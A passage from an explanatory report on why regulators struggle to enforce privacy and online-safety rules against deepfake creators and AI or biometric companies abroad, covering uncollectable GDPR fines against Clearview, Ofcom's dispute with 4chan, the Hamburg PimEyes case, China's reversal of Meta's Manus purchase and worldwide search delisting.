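French lawmakers seem to have expected this problem, because several provisions involve a person or company within legal reach. The influencer must have professional liability insurance from an insurer established in the EU, so a customer harmed by a promotion may be able to get compensation without going to Dubai. This depends on the influencer buying a policy, and insurers do not normally pay for deliberate wrongdoing.

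Joint liability looks more useful. Article 8 makes the advertiser, the influencer and any agent jointly liable for damage they cause to others in carrying out their contract. Suppose a cosmetics firm in Paris pays an influencer in Dubai to promote a cream, and the promotion leads a customer to use it in a way that burns her skin. If the law makes the influencer liable, the customer can claim the full amount from the firm. The same article requires contracts above a minimum value for promotions aimed at France to be in writing and subject to French law. None of this helps if the advertiser and any agent are also in Dubai.

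The law was slow to take effect. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, found that the government had adopted only one of the five decrees needed to fill in the details, a technical measure that strengthened the consumer-protection authority's powers against illegal promotions. It attributed the delay to discussions with the European Commission. The 2024 amendment, which included an exemption for the rest of Europe, again left the details of the labels and insurance to decrees. It is unclear how often France has enforced the law against anyone in Dubai.

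The French law offers little to the woman in Vienna because it regulates paid promotion, and a sexual deepfake doesn't promote anything. If the man also advertised a betting site or a crypto-asset to French followers, authorities could pursue him for that, and if he used her AI-generated face in the advertisement, he would have to label it. The label would be for his audience, and the law would still give her no right to have the picture removed.

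## Why can fines seldom be collected abroad?

An authority can collect a fine from any property the creator has left in its country. If everything the creator owns is abroad, the authority needs help from the state where the property is, and most states refuse to collect each other's fines.

Kastlová's study for the EDPB used one such fine as its example. The Dutch data protection authority had fined Locatefamily.com €525,000 for not appointing a representative in the EU. The website apparently compiles public information about people into files that others can consult. Kastlová describes the business as American, although one of her footnotes suggests that the authority wasn't sure who ran it.

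The Dutch authority asked how to collect the money in the United States, whether it could investigate there, whether a Dutch court judgment would help, and whether the answers might differ in states with their own privacy laws, such as California. Kastlová concluded that a GDPR fine would "with very high probability" be unenforceable in the United States, even if a European court had confirmed it. She wrote as an outside expert, and her study does not necessarily reflect the EDPB's official position.

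### From the decision to a foreign court

An authority needs another state's consent to investigate there, so the difficulty begins before there is a fine to collect. Some authorities have carried out audits abroad with that consent. Without it, they have to rely mainly on what they can find from home. That may prove that a deepfake is online, but it probably won't show how much its maker earns, which matters when the maximum fine depends on turnover.

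The authority also has to notify the creator, since lack of notice is a common reason for a foreign court to reject a decision. Greece had trouble doing this when it fined Clearview AI, the American facial recognition company that is fighting its British fine in court. The Greek authority sent its decision through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, where Clearview lists its address. More than two years after the fine, the consulate reported that "no representative showed up to receive it", according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon. Italy also tried its consulate in New York and got no reply. The Italian state's lawyers then advised hiring an American law firm.

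Suppose the letter does arrive and the creator ignores it. International law does not oblige states to recognise each other's administrative decisions, and an authority's fine is one of these. Nor is there a general duty to recognise foreign court judgments. Unless a treaty applies, the foreign court follows its own country's law. The details vary, but Kastlová lists some common conditions:

- The authority or court that made the decision had jurisdiction over the defendant and the subject.
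- The defendant received notice and had an opportunity for a fair hearing.
- Nobody obtained the decision by fraud.
- The decision is final.
- Enforcing it would not violate the public policy of the country where the creator now lives.

A fine can meet all these conditions and still be impossible to collect abroad, because courts in most countries don't enforce foreign penal or tax laws. Some also refuse to enforce foreign public law in general. Kastlová quotes the leading English textbook, by Dicey, Morris and Collins, which says that English courts cannot hear an action to enforce a foreign state's "penal, revenue or other public law".

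So if the man from Lyon had moved to London instead of Dubai, the French authority probably could not sue him there for an unpaid GDPR fine. It would have to find property he had left in the EU, or hope that the British authority opened its own case under the UK GDPR.

American courts have justified the rule against enforcing foreign penalties by saying that judges should not advance a foreign government's interests and might offend a foreign state by examining its public policy. These reasons seem weaker when both countries forbid the same conduct. Kastlová thinks a similar local law could help an authority argue for an exception based on comity, the respect courts show other countries' decisions. But she knew of no case in which an American court had enforced a foreign penalty for that reason.

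### Punishment or compensation?

In the United States, state law mostly governs the enforcement of foreign judgments, but a foreign authority would gain little by looking for a more favorable state. By 2024, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted a 2005 uniform law on foreign money judgments, and nine more used its 1962 predecessor. Both versions exclude fines and other penalties, and courts in the remaining states generally follow the same rule.

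Whether something is a penalty depends on its purpose, not on whether the foreign law is civil or criminal, or whether the money goes to a government or a private person. In *Huntington v Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court distinguished between punishing an offence against the public and giving a remedy to a person the defendant had injured.

| Foreign decision | Would an American court enforce it? |
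|---|---|
| A GDPR fine | Very probably not |
| A European judgment confirming the fine | Very probably not |
| Punitive damages for a private person | Probably not |
| A regulator's investigation costs | A court in Arizona did in 2001 |
| Repayment of money a government had awarded | A court in New York did in 1962 |
| Compensation for a person who suffered harm | Probably, if it meets the other conditions |

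In the Arizona case, the securities regulator in Alberta, Canada, found that a Mr Ryckman had committed fraud. It banned him from trading and charged him nearly $500,000 for the cost of the investigation, but did not fine him. The Arizona court enforced a Canadian judgment for those costs.

In the New York case, a German administrative tribunal had revoked a payment to a former German national and demanded the money back. He argued that the demand was not a court judgment, but the New York court enforced it because he could have challenged it in a German court and had not.

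A data protection authority might therefore be able to recover its investigation costs in the United States, though Kastlová calls the prospects "uncertain at best". The authority would also need the power under its own law to charge the creator for those costs. Even if this worked, it would reimburse the authority without punishing the creator.

Kastlová also suggests that authorities could advise people who complain to sue for compensation themselves. If the man in the invented case lived in the United States, a claim by the woman in Vienna might be easier to enforce than a fine. But she would have to pay for two sets of proceedings, one in Europe to win the judgment and another in the United States to enforce it.

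An American court may also refuse to enforce a European fine if the defendant had no meaningful connection with the country that imposed it. Kastlová doubts that Locatefamily had such a connection if it had only collected public data about people there. A defendant who takes part in the foreign case without disputing jurisdiction may lose the right to dispute it later. A creator with no assets or presence in Europe therefore has a reason to ignore an authority's letters, or to reply only that the authority has no jurisdiction.

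### Yahoo! and the French penalties

The closest American case to a GDPR fine is *Yahoo! v LICRA*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2006. Yahoo had let people sell Nazi memorabilia on its auction site, which broke French criminal law. French antiracism groups, led by LICRA, sued in France, and the court ordered Yahoo to restrict French users' access to the listings and set a penalty for each day of delay. Yahoo partly complied, and the French court never imposed the penalties.

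Yahoo then asked the American courts to declare the French orders unenforceable in the United States. The appeals court thought it was too early to decide whether enforcing them would violate the right to free speech, partly because the orders were provisional and it was unclear whether Yahoo was still breaking them. But it said it was "exceedingly unlikely" that any American court would enforce the penalties, because the money would have gone to the French government and would not have compensated the groups that sued.

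This remark came up when the court considered whether Yahoo would suffer if it had to wait for an answer. France was so unlikely to collect the penalties that Yahoo's fear of them was a poor argument for deciding the case.

None of the American rulings Kastlová analyses dealt with a GDPR fine, so her conclusion is a prediction. It seems likely to be right, because American courts have followed the rule against enforcing foreign penalties since the nineteenth century.

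### How the 2024 study differs from the 2021 one

A 2021 study for the EDPB warned that GDPR fines might be unenforceable abroad. According to Solomon, the study treated the fines as matters of public law and called for more international cooperation.

Kastlová agrees with the 2021 study about the fines but criticises it on two points. According to the 2021 study, the American "act of state doctrine" might let courts recognise the acts of foreign governments, which she calls misleading. The doctrine stops American judges from questioning the validity of what a foreign government does on its own territory, but it doesn't help that government collect money in America. She also thinks the study's discussion of investigations abroad left out the main issue, which is whether international law permits them.

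Her study's conclusion about the United States is therefore more pessimistic. It is also more useful to an authority deciding whether to try to collect a fine there, because one that relied on the act of state doctrine could spend years on a claim with almost no chance of success.

### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview is the clearest test of whether large fines are easier to collect than small ones. Four EU authorities have fined it, and Solomon and the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia found that it had paid nothing by April 2025.

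| Authority | Announced | Amount | Paid by April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | Nothing |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Nothing |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Nothing |
| France | May 2023 | €5.2 million, for not obeying the first decision | Nothing |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Nothing |

After the Dutch fine, Clearview's chief legal officer said that the company had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The authorities reject this argument, but even if they are right about the law, they can't collect the fines as long as Clearview owns nothing in Europe. Clearview did not respond at any stage of the Greek case, and it skipped the hearing in the French one.

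Greece's tax authority would normally collect such a fine, but it could not begin because Clearview has no economic activity in the country. The Greek data protection authority seems to have expected this. It had considered a formal reprimand, but chose the maximum fine as a symbol of how seriously it took the violations. "We don't expect to get the payment," an official told Solomon, describing the strategy as "name and shame".

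Naming and shaming works best on a company whose customers care, and a Greek fine is unlikely to put off US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, one of Clearview's largest clients.

The European decisions may still have helped to keep Clearview out of the European market. The Dutch authority has warned Dutch organisations, from which it can collect fines, that they could face large penalties for using the service. It is also investigating whether Clearview's directors are personally liable. Holding them liable could have more effect than another fine on the company, because a director may own a house in Europe or want to travel there. None of these measures removes people's photographs from the database, and Clearview appears not to have deleted them.

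### 4chan against Ofcom

The UK has had similar trouble with 4chan, an American message board. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, whose rules for websites and apps can cover foreign services available to people in the UK.

In 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its worldwide revenue and its assessment of the risk that users would come across illegal content. 4chan did not provide them. The fines followed in two stages:

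| Date | Reason | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Not providing the information | £20,000, plus daily penalties that reached £6,000 |
| March 2026 | No effective age checks to keep children from pornography | £450,000 |
| March 2026 | No adequate assessment of the risk from illegal content | £50,000 |
| March 2026 | Missing information in its terms of service | £20,000 |

Ofcom threatened 4chan with a further penalty of £500 a day if it had not introduced age checks by 2 April 2026, according to its *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users*. The daily penalty would stop by 1 June, so it could add no more than £30,000.

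On 27 August 2025, before Ofcom had fined it, 4chan sued the regulator in Washington, D.C., together with Kiwi Farms, another American forum. They relied on the constitutional rights to free speech, protection from unreasonable searches and protection from self-incrimination (Taylor Wessing, 2025). They also argued that Ofcom had not delivered some of its documents in the way a US-UK treaty requires.

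Ofcom replied that it was part of a foreign state and therefore immune from the lawsuit. It also answered the free-speech argument when it announced the March fines, saying that the Act protects people in the UK and "doesn't require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see", as Newswav reported.

4chan could check the ages of British visitors, or block them, without changing anything for American readers. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that Britain is censoring Americans, but it doesn't fully answer 4chan's objection. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, the website's lawyer, Byrne (2026), accepts that the UK has a right to block the site on its own, but argues that his client has a constitutional right not to help.

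On 15 September 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the lawsuit. Foreign states can lose their immunity when they engage in commercial activity, but he held that Ofcom was regulating, not doing business. He wrote that the websites had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that the judge did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violated the right to free speech, or whether it could collect its fines in America.

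In passages that Byrne quotes, the judge noted that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and he cited a 1995 case in which a court had refused to enforce a British judgment for that reason. He added that a court might refuse to enforce a penal judgment even if it was compatible with the Constitution. He did not need these remarks to decide the case, so they do not bind later courts, but they agree with what the appeals court said about Yahoo.

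Each side could therefore claim a partial win, since Ofcom can keep fining 4chan but 4chan can probably keep refusing to pay. At one point Ofcom sent 4chan its bank details with a renewed demand for the £520,000. Byrne replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*. No report of an appeal had appeared by early December 2026.

### How many of Ofcom's fines get paid?

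Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee on 20 October 2026 that if foreign courts "get in our way", Ofcom will at some point have to accept that it can't collect its fines. Under the rule in Dicey, English courts would likewise refuse to enforce an American regulator's fine, even if no one raised a free-speech objection.

By then, websites and companies had paid two of the eleven fines Ofcom had imposed under the Act since March 2025, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Of the sites that had not paid, four had blocked visitors from the UK and three were still running unchanged.

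The four sites that blocked British visitors show why the share of fines paid is a poor measure of success. Ofcom got no money from them, but children in the UK can no longer open these sites as easily as before. Byrne says Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. If that is right, most platforms chose to cooperate with a regulator that probably couldn't make them pay. But some may not have answered, and Byrne has an interest in making his clients look exceptional.

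Blocking British visitors can also protect a website from the consequences of not paying a fine. Ofcom can ask a court to restrict a site's business in the UK, but an unpaid fine alone is not enough reason if the site has since complied or blocked British users. Oliver Griffiths, who leads Ofcom's online-safety work, asked for this rule to change in a letter to the House of Lords (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). He called recovering money from overseas sites with no British assets "particularly challenging".

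### American laws on foreign speech cases

A US federal law, the SPEECH Act of 2010, bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law too. Kastlová notes that the rule defines defamation broadly, to include claims for compensation for injury caused by speech.

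This could matter to the woman in Vienna if the man lived in Texas. The rule against penalties would not block a compensation award, but he could argue that the video was speech and that the SPEECH Act protected him. His argument would probably be weaker for a realistic sexual deepfake of a private person than for a satirical video of a politician, because he would be more likely to lose under American law as well.

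Two bills pending in Congress in October 2026, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would go further. According to Byrne, who supports the GRANITE Act, they would remove immunity from foreign authorities that try to censor Americans and let those Americans sue them. Each bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

The bills would barely affect whether a foreign fine can be collected in the United States, because American courts already refuse to enforce foreign penalties. But they would increase the risk to the regulator. At present, Ofcom loses little beyond its own costs when it fines an American website that ignores it. Under these bills, 4chan could bring its lawsuit again without facing the obstacle that defeated it in September. A regulator might then hesitate to write to a small American forum, even one that had plainly broken British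 law.

### What it would take to collect a fine in Dubai

Suppose the French or Austrian authority fines the man in Dubai under the GDPR. Kastlová's detailed analysis concerns the United States, but the general principles she describes suggest what the authority would need if he owned nothing in the EU:

1. It must have jurisdiction over the video under the GDPR, and a court in Dubai must accept that claim.
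2. It must find out who he is and notify him in a way that the court recognises.
3. He must have had a fair chance to defend himself and to appeal, and the decision must be final.
4. A treaty or a law of the United Arab Emirates must allow the court to enforce a foreign administrative fine.
5. He must have money or property there that the court can reach.

The fourth requirement is probably the hardest to meet. The 2019 Hague Convention on foreign judgments, in force for most of the EU since September 2023, would not help because it excludes administrative matters and privacy. Free speech might be less of an obstacle than in the United States, since a court in Dubai seems unlikely to reject a fine on the ground that free speech protects a sexual deepfake. But the rule against enforcing foreign penalties applies even if the judge disapproves of what the defendant did.

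A fine under the AI Act would face the same obstacles, and might not be worth the expense of collecting. The maximum fine for the small business in the earlier example was €14,000, and an authority could easily spend that much on lawyers in Dubai.

The regulator would do better to look for the creator's property in Europe, such as a flat in Lyon or money that a company in the EU owes him for advertising or subscriptions.

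The fine remains due even if nobody can collect it right away. If the creator inherits a house in France a few years later, or moves back there, the authorities can try again, provided the time limit for collection hasn't expired.

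## Can an AI company escape a regulator by moving?

A company that moves abroad usually leaves more behind than an individual creator does. It may still have staff, subsidiaries, investors or bank accounts in the old country, and the state can act on any of them. Even so, two AI companies that moved fared very differently.

PimEyes is a face search engine that began in Poland. It later gave addresses in the Seychelles and Belize, then in Dubai, and it is still running although a German data protection authority considers its practices unlawful. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks on its own. The company moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought it. China ordered the companies to undo the sale, and they did.

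### Five years in Hamburg

PimEyes lets anyone upload a photo of a stranger and find other pictures of the same face online. It measures features such as the distances between the eyes, nose and mouth, and compares them with billions of other faces (Köver, 2026, *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*). The results link to the pages where the pictures appeared, which can easily lead to a person's name, home or workplace. Users in Germany can pay €32.90 a month to search for up to 75 faces a day.

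On 31 July 2020 Matthias Marx, a member of the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, complained about PimEyes to the data protection authority in Hamburg. The case was delayed partly because it was unclear whether PimEyes had an establishment in Poland, which would normally have made the Polish authority the lead.

The privacy group noyb, which represented Marx from May 2021, has published a log of the case, and PPC Land continues the story to 2026:

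- In July 2021, almost a year after the complaint, noyb told Hamburg that the Polish authority did not have the case.
- In August 2022 Hamburg said that Poland was not competent because PimEyes had no establishment there, though the Polish authority might act if someone proved otherwise. Hamburg also said that it could not enforce a decision. noyb asked for one anyway.
- In November 2022 Hamburg said it needed more information to show that PimEyes had an establishment in the EU.
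- In October 2023 noyb sent information from the Polish company register and the address that PimEyes had used.
- In October 2024 Hamburg said it would look at new possibilities, and asked for documents from four years earlier. In December noyb replied that Marx had not yet found them.

The Hamburg authority finally decided the case on 7 November 2025. According to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*, the authority assumed that PimEyes had acted unlawfully and should have answered Marx's requests to see and delete his data. But it decided only to send the company an "information letter", because PimEyes was based in Dubai and did not respond to enquiries.

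The Hamburg authority's position in 2022 is hard to follow. If PimEyes had no establishment in Poland or anywhere else in the EU, no other authority was going to lead the case, and Hamburg could have decided it then instead of taking more than three more years. It made sense to look for a Polish office, because one might have had staff and a bank account that an EU authority could reach, but Hamburg seems to have left much of the search to noyb.

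PimEyes may not have moved to Dubai in any real sense. noyb says Hamburg apparently never checked whether the changing addresses on the company's website were correct. PimEyes seems to have gained the advantages of leaving the EU without giving the proof that the EDPB expects when a company moves within it.

### Would an order have been pointless?

Marx sued the authority on 30 April 2026, with support from noyb and the Chaos Computer Club. The club's statement, *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (kantorkel, 2026), says the authority closed the case merely because it suspected that it could not have enforced any measures. If Marx wins, the authority will have to reconsider his complaint.

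The authority had not commented publicly on the lawsuit when PPC Land reported it, so these accounts of the authority's reasons come from its opponents. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

If those accounts are accurate, the authority can still argue that pursuing a company that ignores letters takes staff away from cases where they could achieve something. Clearview's unpaid fines suggest that PimEyes would not pay either.

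However, Clearview's location outside the EU had not stopped the same Hamburg authority from issuing an order against it on a complaint from the same man. In 2021, after an 11-month investigation, the authority ordered the American company to delete the numerical record of Marx's face and confirm the deletion, according to Biometric Update's *Delete one person’s biometric records, German Data Protection Authority orders Clearview AI*. Clearview had a known address, which may explain some of the difference.

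Felix Mikolasch, a lawyer at noyb, argues that the authority can't stop work just because its measures might fail, since that is always possible. This argument is convincing for a deletion order. Hamburg had already concluded that PimEyes was acting unlawfully, so an order would have taken little more work than the information letter. PimEyes might have ignored it, as Rotondo ignored his notices from Australia, but those notices later raised his penalty. The argument is weaker for a large fine, which takes longer to prepare and may bring in nothing.

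### What could Hamburg still do?

noyb lists three measures that it thinks remain possible, all of them aimed at something or someone other than an office in Dubai.

The Hamburg authority could freeze PimEyes' funds in Europe. German customers pay for subscriptions, so a payment company in the EU may hold some of their money for a time. But the GDPR does not list freezing assets among the authorities' powers, so the Hamburg authority would probably have to fine PimEyes first and then use German law to secure the money.

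It could also require PimEyes' service providers to delete data, if any of them are in the EU or have a business there. PimEyes could respond by moving the data to a provider elsewhere.

The last suggestion is to act directly against the managing director, who is Georgian. PimEyes has changed owners, and Köver reports that it now belongs to a Georgian businessman. Georgia is outside the EU, so, as with Clearview's directors, the outcome would depend largely on the managing director's ties to Europe.

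Nobody can tell from outside whether any of this would work, but the Hamburg regulator could learn a lot without sending staff to Dubai. It could start by buying a €32.90 subscription to see which company takes the payment.

### A ban with no regulator

The EU has since passed a second law, the AI Act, that seems to apply to PimEyes. It bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. According to noyb, PimEyes continuously scans the internet for new faces, so it could hardly argue that it had finished building its database before the ban began.

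The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, but Germany did not choose an authority to enforce it until the summer of 2026. It chose the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as energy and telecommunications. Köver reports that the agency had received one complaint about PimEyes by October. The agency can investigate without a complaint, but it would not say whether it had started an investigation, because it does not comment on planned or current proceedings.

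The AI Act therefore gives Germany another authority that could act, and a higher maximum fine than the GDPR allows. It doesn't make the company easier to find. The Bundesnetzagentur can ask PimEyes for documents to establish whether the ban applies, but Hamburg's enquiries went unanswered for years.

### Manus leaves China

Manus moved more openly. A Chinese disputes lawyer has traced its history in an article for the legal publisher Chambers, which supplies most of these dates:

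| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | A company called Beijing Butterfly Effect is set up in China; its engineers reportedly build an early version of Manus |
| Around 2023 | The Singapore company that now operates Manus is set up |
| March 2025 | Manus launches |
| Mid-2025 | The headquarters and most of the staff in China move to Singapore |
| 29 December 2025 | Manus announces that it is joining Meta |
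| 8 January 2026 | China's commerce ministry says it will assess the deal |
| 27 April 2026 | China prohibits the acquisition and orders the parties to undo it |
| 1 September 2026 | Manus announces that it is independent again |

By December 2025, Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and said its annual recurring revenue had passed US$100 million. Meta, an American company, bought Manus, which was formally Singaporean, for a price that press estimates put at US$2 billion to US$2.5 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would end its services and operations in China.

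But the founders were still willing to travel to China. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning agency, summoned chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao to Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reports that both men were based in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible violations of investment rules and told them not to leave the country. Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026) adds that they could still travel within China.

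Both agencies were relaying a *Financial Times* report, and other accounts differ. The Chambers article cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had given the founders guidance, not a formal exit ban. China's commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter. Even an informal instruction from the planning agency would have been risky to ignore. Fortune (2026) notes that China routinely stops people from leaving when they may face an investigation.

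### Undoing a finished sale

The order of 27 April was a single sentence and gave no reasons. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), by the American law firm O'Melveny, says it was the first time China had used its security review of foreign investment to undo a completed deal. Under Chinese law, the companies could not appeal to a court or ask the government to reconsider.

Meta had already integrated Manus into its business. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told Meta staff to phase it out. Some users had to back up and restore their data during the separation. According to the Chambers article, such a merger probably can't be fully reversed, because the companies have already shared data and combined their teams.

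In its September announcement, Manus said that its founding team would continue to lead the company, but did not say who owned it. In June, its early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, were planning to buy it back for US$2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. China clearly stopped Meta from keeping the company, but it is less clear how much of Manus it brought back to China.

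### Which legal ties did China rely on?

The Manus case was about foreign investment rather than privacy. China's commerce ministry also said it would assess compliance with export controls and rules on sending data abroad, but no authority has publicly found that Manus or Meta broke them. O'Melveny explains that these rules would not have let officials undo the change of ownership anyway. Officials could have undone it under competition law, but they would have needed a long review, evidence of harm to competition and published reasons.

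The security review covers direct and indirect foreign investment in China that affects or could affect national security. In sensitive sectors, foreign investors must notify the authorities before they take control of a business. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, notes that control can include a strong influence over a company's technology, staff or finances, even without a majority of the shares.

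The hard part was showing that buying a company in Singapore counted as investing in China. The order gave no reasons, so lawyers have had to reconstruct the argument.

The order prohibited the foreign acquisition of the Manus "project", without naming a company. The Chambers article infers from this wording that China treated Manus as a continuous undertaking that had begun with Chinese engineers in Beijing and kept the same product and team after it moved. In early 2025 Xiao still held 28 per cent of the Beijing company. On this view, the early work in China provided the legal connection, and the sale to Meta gave the authorities a reason to use it.

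Zhou and Dong (2026) argue in *China rejects foreign acquisition of an AI agent project* that Manus moved its algorithms, data and other assets out of China without getting the required approvals, so those assets still belonged to a Chinese enterprise when Meta bought them. They also point out that the founders had dissolved the team in China but kept their Chinese companies. They say the move to Singapore did not itself require a security review, because a Chinese founder still controlled the business.

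That argument would give China the clearest connection, but it assumes that Manus needed approvals it did not get, which the authorities have not publicly confirmed. The Chambers article finds no public evidence that China's export controls covered Manus's technology. The control list's entry for AI interfaces, for example, applies only to technology designed specifically for Chinese or the languages of China's minorities. Zhou and Dong may be right about what the authorities thought, but they have not shown that the law required those approvals.

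The connection based on where the work began has a different weakness, because it is hard to say when that connection ends. Manus had already moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff. If that did not end the connection, a founder might need to wait several years, replace the original technology or close every Chinese company before selling, and the order does not specify which. This uncertainty may suit a government that wants to discourage others from doing the same.

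Like China, the United States has looked past a company's registered address. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but the United States treated it as Chinese-controlled and in 2024 passed a law requiring it to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the market. A joint venture with majority American ownership took over that business in early 2026. The Chambers article notes that the American connection was much more explicit, because TikTok had about 170 million users in the country. The United States also gave its reasons, and ByteDance could challenge the law in court.

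### What each state could reach

Comparing these two cases helps identify what a state can hold on to after a company has left. But two cases can't prove a general rule, and these differ in subject as well as in outcome.

| | Hamburg and PimEyes | China and Manus |
|---|---|---|
| People | A Georgian managing director | Two founders who came to Beijing when summoned |
| Companies and money | Perhaps customer payments or service providers in the EU | Chinese companies that the founders had kept, and Chinese investors |
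| Technology | A database whose location is unclear | Software whose early development took place in China |
| What the state wanted from the company | To answer a request and delete data | To undo a sale |
| Time taken | More than five years to reach a decision | Four months from the announcement of the sale to the order |

China's greatest advantage was probably its access to the founders. Chinese officials had no power to seize servers in Singapore or question Meta's staff in California, but they could speak to the two people whose work Meta had wanted to buy. An AI company can move its software abroad quickly, but the people who know how to develop it may still have relatives, property or other companies in their home country. Nothing suggests that the Hamburg authority had similar leverage over anyone at PimEyes.

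China also had an easier task. Meta is one of the world's best-known companies, and anyone could see whether it still owned Manus. Hamburg was dealing with a company whose address was uncertain, and even a promise to delete Marx's data would have been difficult to check. A state can often block a sale by pressuring one buyer, but to stop a search engine it has to reach whoever runs it or enough of the businesses that keep it online.

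The early work in Beijing helped China mainly by giving it a legal argument. Chinese engineers had already taken their knowledge to Singapore, and the order could not make Meta's staff forget whatever they had learned from them. PimEyes had similar origins in Poland. Anything it did with personal data there would have met the GDPR's establishment test, but this would not have helped an authority find the database years later.

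### How badly each state wanted to act

China had a strategic motive. Zhou and Dong write that the sale would have helped an American competitor fill gaps in its AI products, to China's disadvantage, and that other Chinese start-ups might have done the same. The Chambers article presents the order as a warning to such start-ups. The planning agency that issued it is one of the most powerful bodies in the Chinese government.

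The Hamburg authority is the regulator for one German state, and it had a complaint from one man. Millions of people may be in the PimEyes database, but most of them don't know it, and no European industry loses a valuable company if the search engine stays online. The authority is independent of the federal government, so the government's plans for biometric surveillance don't explain the authority's decision. The government's wishes may also be mixed, though. The Chaos Computer Club says that official inaction has made services like PimEyes seem normal enough to serve as a model for those plans.

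Comparing the cases of PimEyes and Manus can't show that Hamburg failed because it didn't try hard enough, since China had both a stronger motive and more to act on. The fines against Clearview and Australia's efforts against Rotondo while he was abroad also suggest that determination achieves little when a company or person has nothing within a regulator's reach. Hamburg apparently never found out whether this is true of PimEyes.

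Hamburg also couldn't simply copy China. Some of China's power came from an order that gave no reasons and allowed no appeal, and from reported limits on the founders' travel, although nobody had publicly accused them of a crime. A European authority is slower because it has to explain its decisions and defend them in court. That doesn't account for the five years spent on an information letter.

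The man who moved from Lyon to Dubai is more like PimEyes than like Manus. He works alone, no government sees his videos as a national asset, and he doesn't need a well-known buyer. If a large company did buy his website, or PimEyes, it would probably have offices and money in the EU, so a regulator could demand that it delete the pictures.

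## Can authorities act on the content instead of the creator?

A creator in Dubai still needs other companies to get a video to viewers in Europe. One company stores the file, another may help people find it, and network operators carry it to their screens. Many of these companies have offices, staff or advertisers in the country where the victim lives, so an authority there can punish them if they disobey. Their powers over the content differ:

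| Company | What it can do | What stays available |
|---|---|---|
| Platform or hosting company | Delete the content, or geoblock it by hiding it from users in one country | Copies elsewhere and, after geoblocking, the original |
| Search engine | Delist a page, so that certain searches no longer lead to it | The page itself |
| App store | Stop offering an app in one country | The app on phones that already have it, and any website |
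| Network operator | Block a website for its own customers | The website, for anyone who gets around the block |
| Payment company | Stop handling the creator's payments | The content, which now earns less |

European authorities can reach Google, although its headquarters are in the United States. Its search engine meets the GDPR's establishment test in France because its French business sells advertising. The EU's Court of Justice considers the search engine and the advertising "inextricably linked", since the advertising pays for the search engine and appears beside its results. A creator can close a studio in Lyon in a week, but Google would have to give up a profitable business to break that link.

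Reorganising a company doesn't necessarily free it from a regulator's demands. In February 2023 Australia's regulator, eSafety, asked Twitter what it was doing about child sexual abuse material. Twitter merged into X Corp. the following month, but Australian courts held that X still had to answer, according to eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal*.

Some platforms are as hard to reach as any creator, as Ofcom found with 4chan. Even when authorities can reach a platform, courts disagree about whether one country can make it remove content worldwide.

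### Google and the French regulator

Since a 2014 ruling against Google in a Spanish case, people in the EU have been able to ask a search engine to remove links from search results for their name. The linked page can stay up and may be lawful. They don't have to prove that the link harmed them, but the public's interest in the information can outweigh their request, for example if they play a role in public life.

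The French data-protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €100,000 for granting delisting requests without applying them to every version of its search engine. Google argued that worldwide delisting would interfere with other countries and disproportionately restrict free expression. France's Council of State asked the Court of Justice what EU law required.

In *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés* (2019), the court agreed with the CNIL that worldwide delisting would protect people most fully, but found that the EU had not required it, although it could have. The court reasoned that many other countries have no right to delisting or approach it differently, and that the balance between privacy and access to information varies around the world. EU lawmakers had struck that balance only for the EU. They had also given data protection authorities procedures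 for reaching joint decisions about viewers inside the EU, but none for viewers outside it.

Google therefore had to delist the links for searches from all member states, not only from France. It also had to prevent people in the EU from reaching the links through such a search, or at least "seriously discourage" them. By then Google was using the user's location to choose which national version to show, whatever address the user typed in. The court left it to the Council of State to decide whether this was enough.

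The court added that EU law doesn't prohibit worldwide delisting. A national authority or court can still order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information under its own country's standards. This fits awkwardly with the rest of the reasoning, because if the EU has no procedure for taking foreign readers' interests into account, a single national authority hardly seems better equipped to do it. The best defence is that the court was interpreting EU law, which had left the question open.

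### Insults on Facebook

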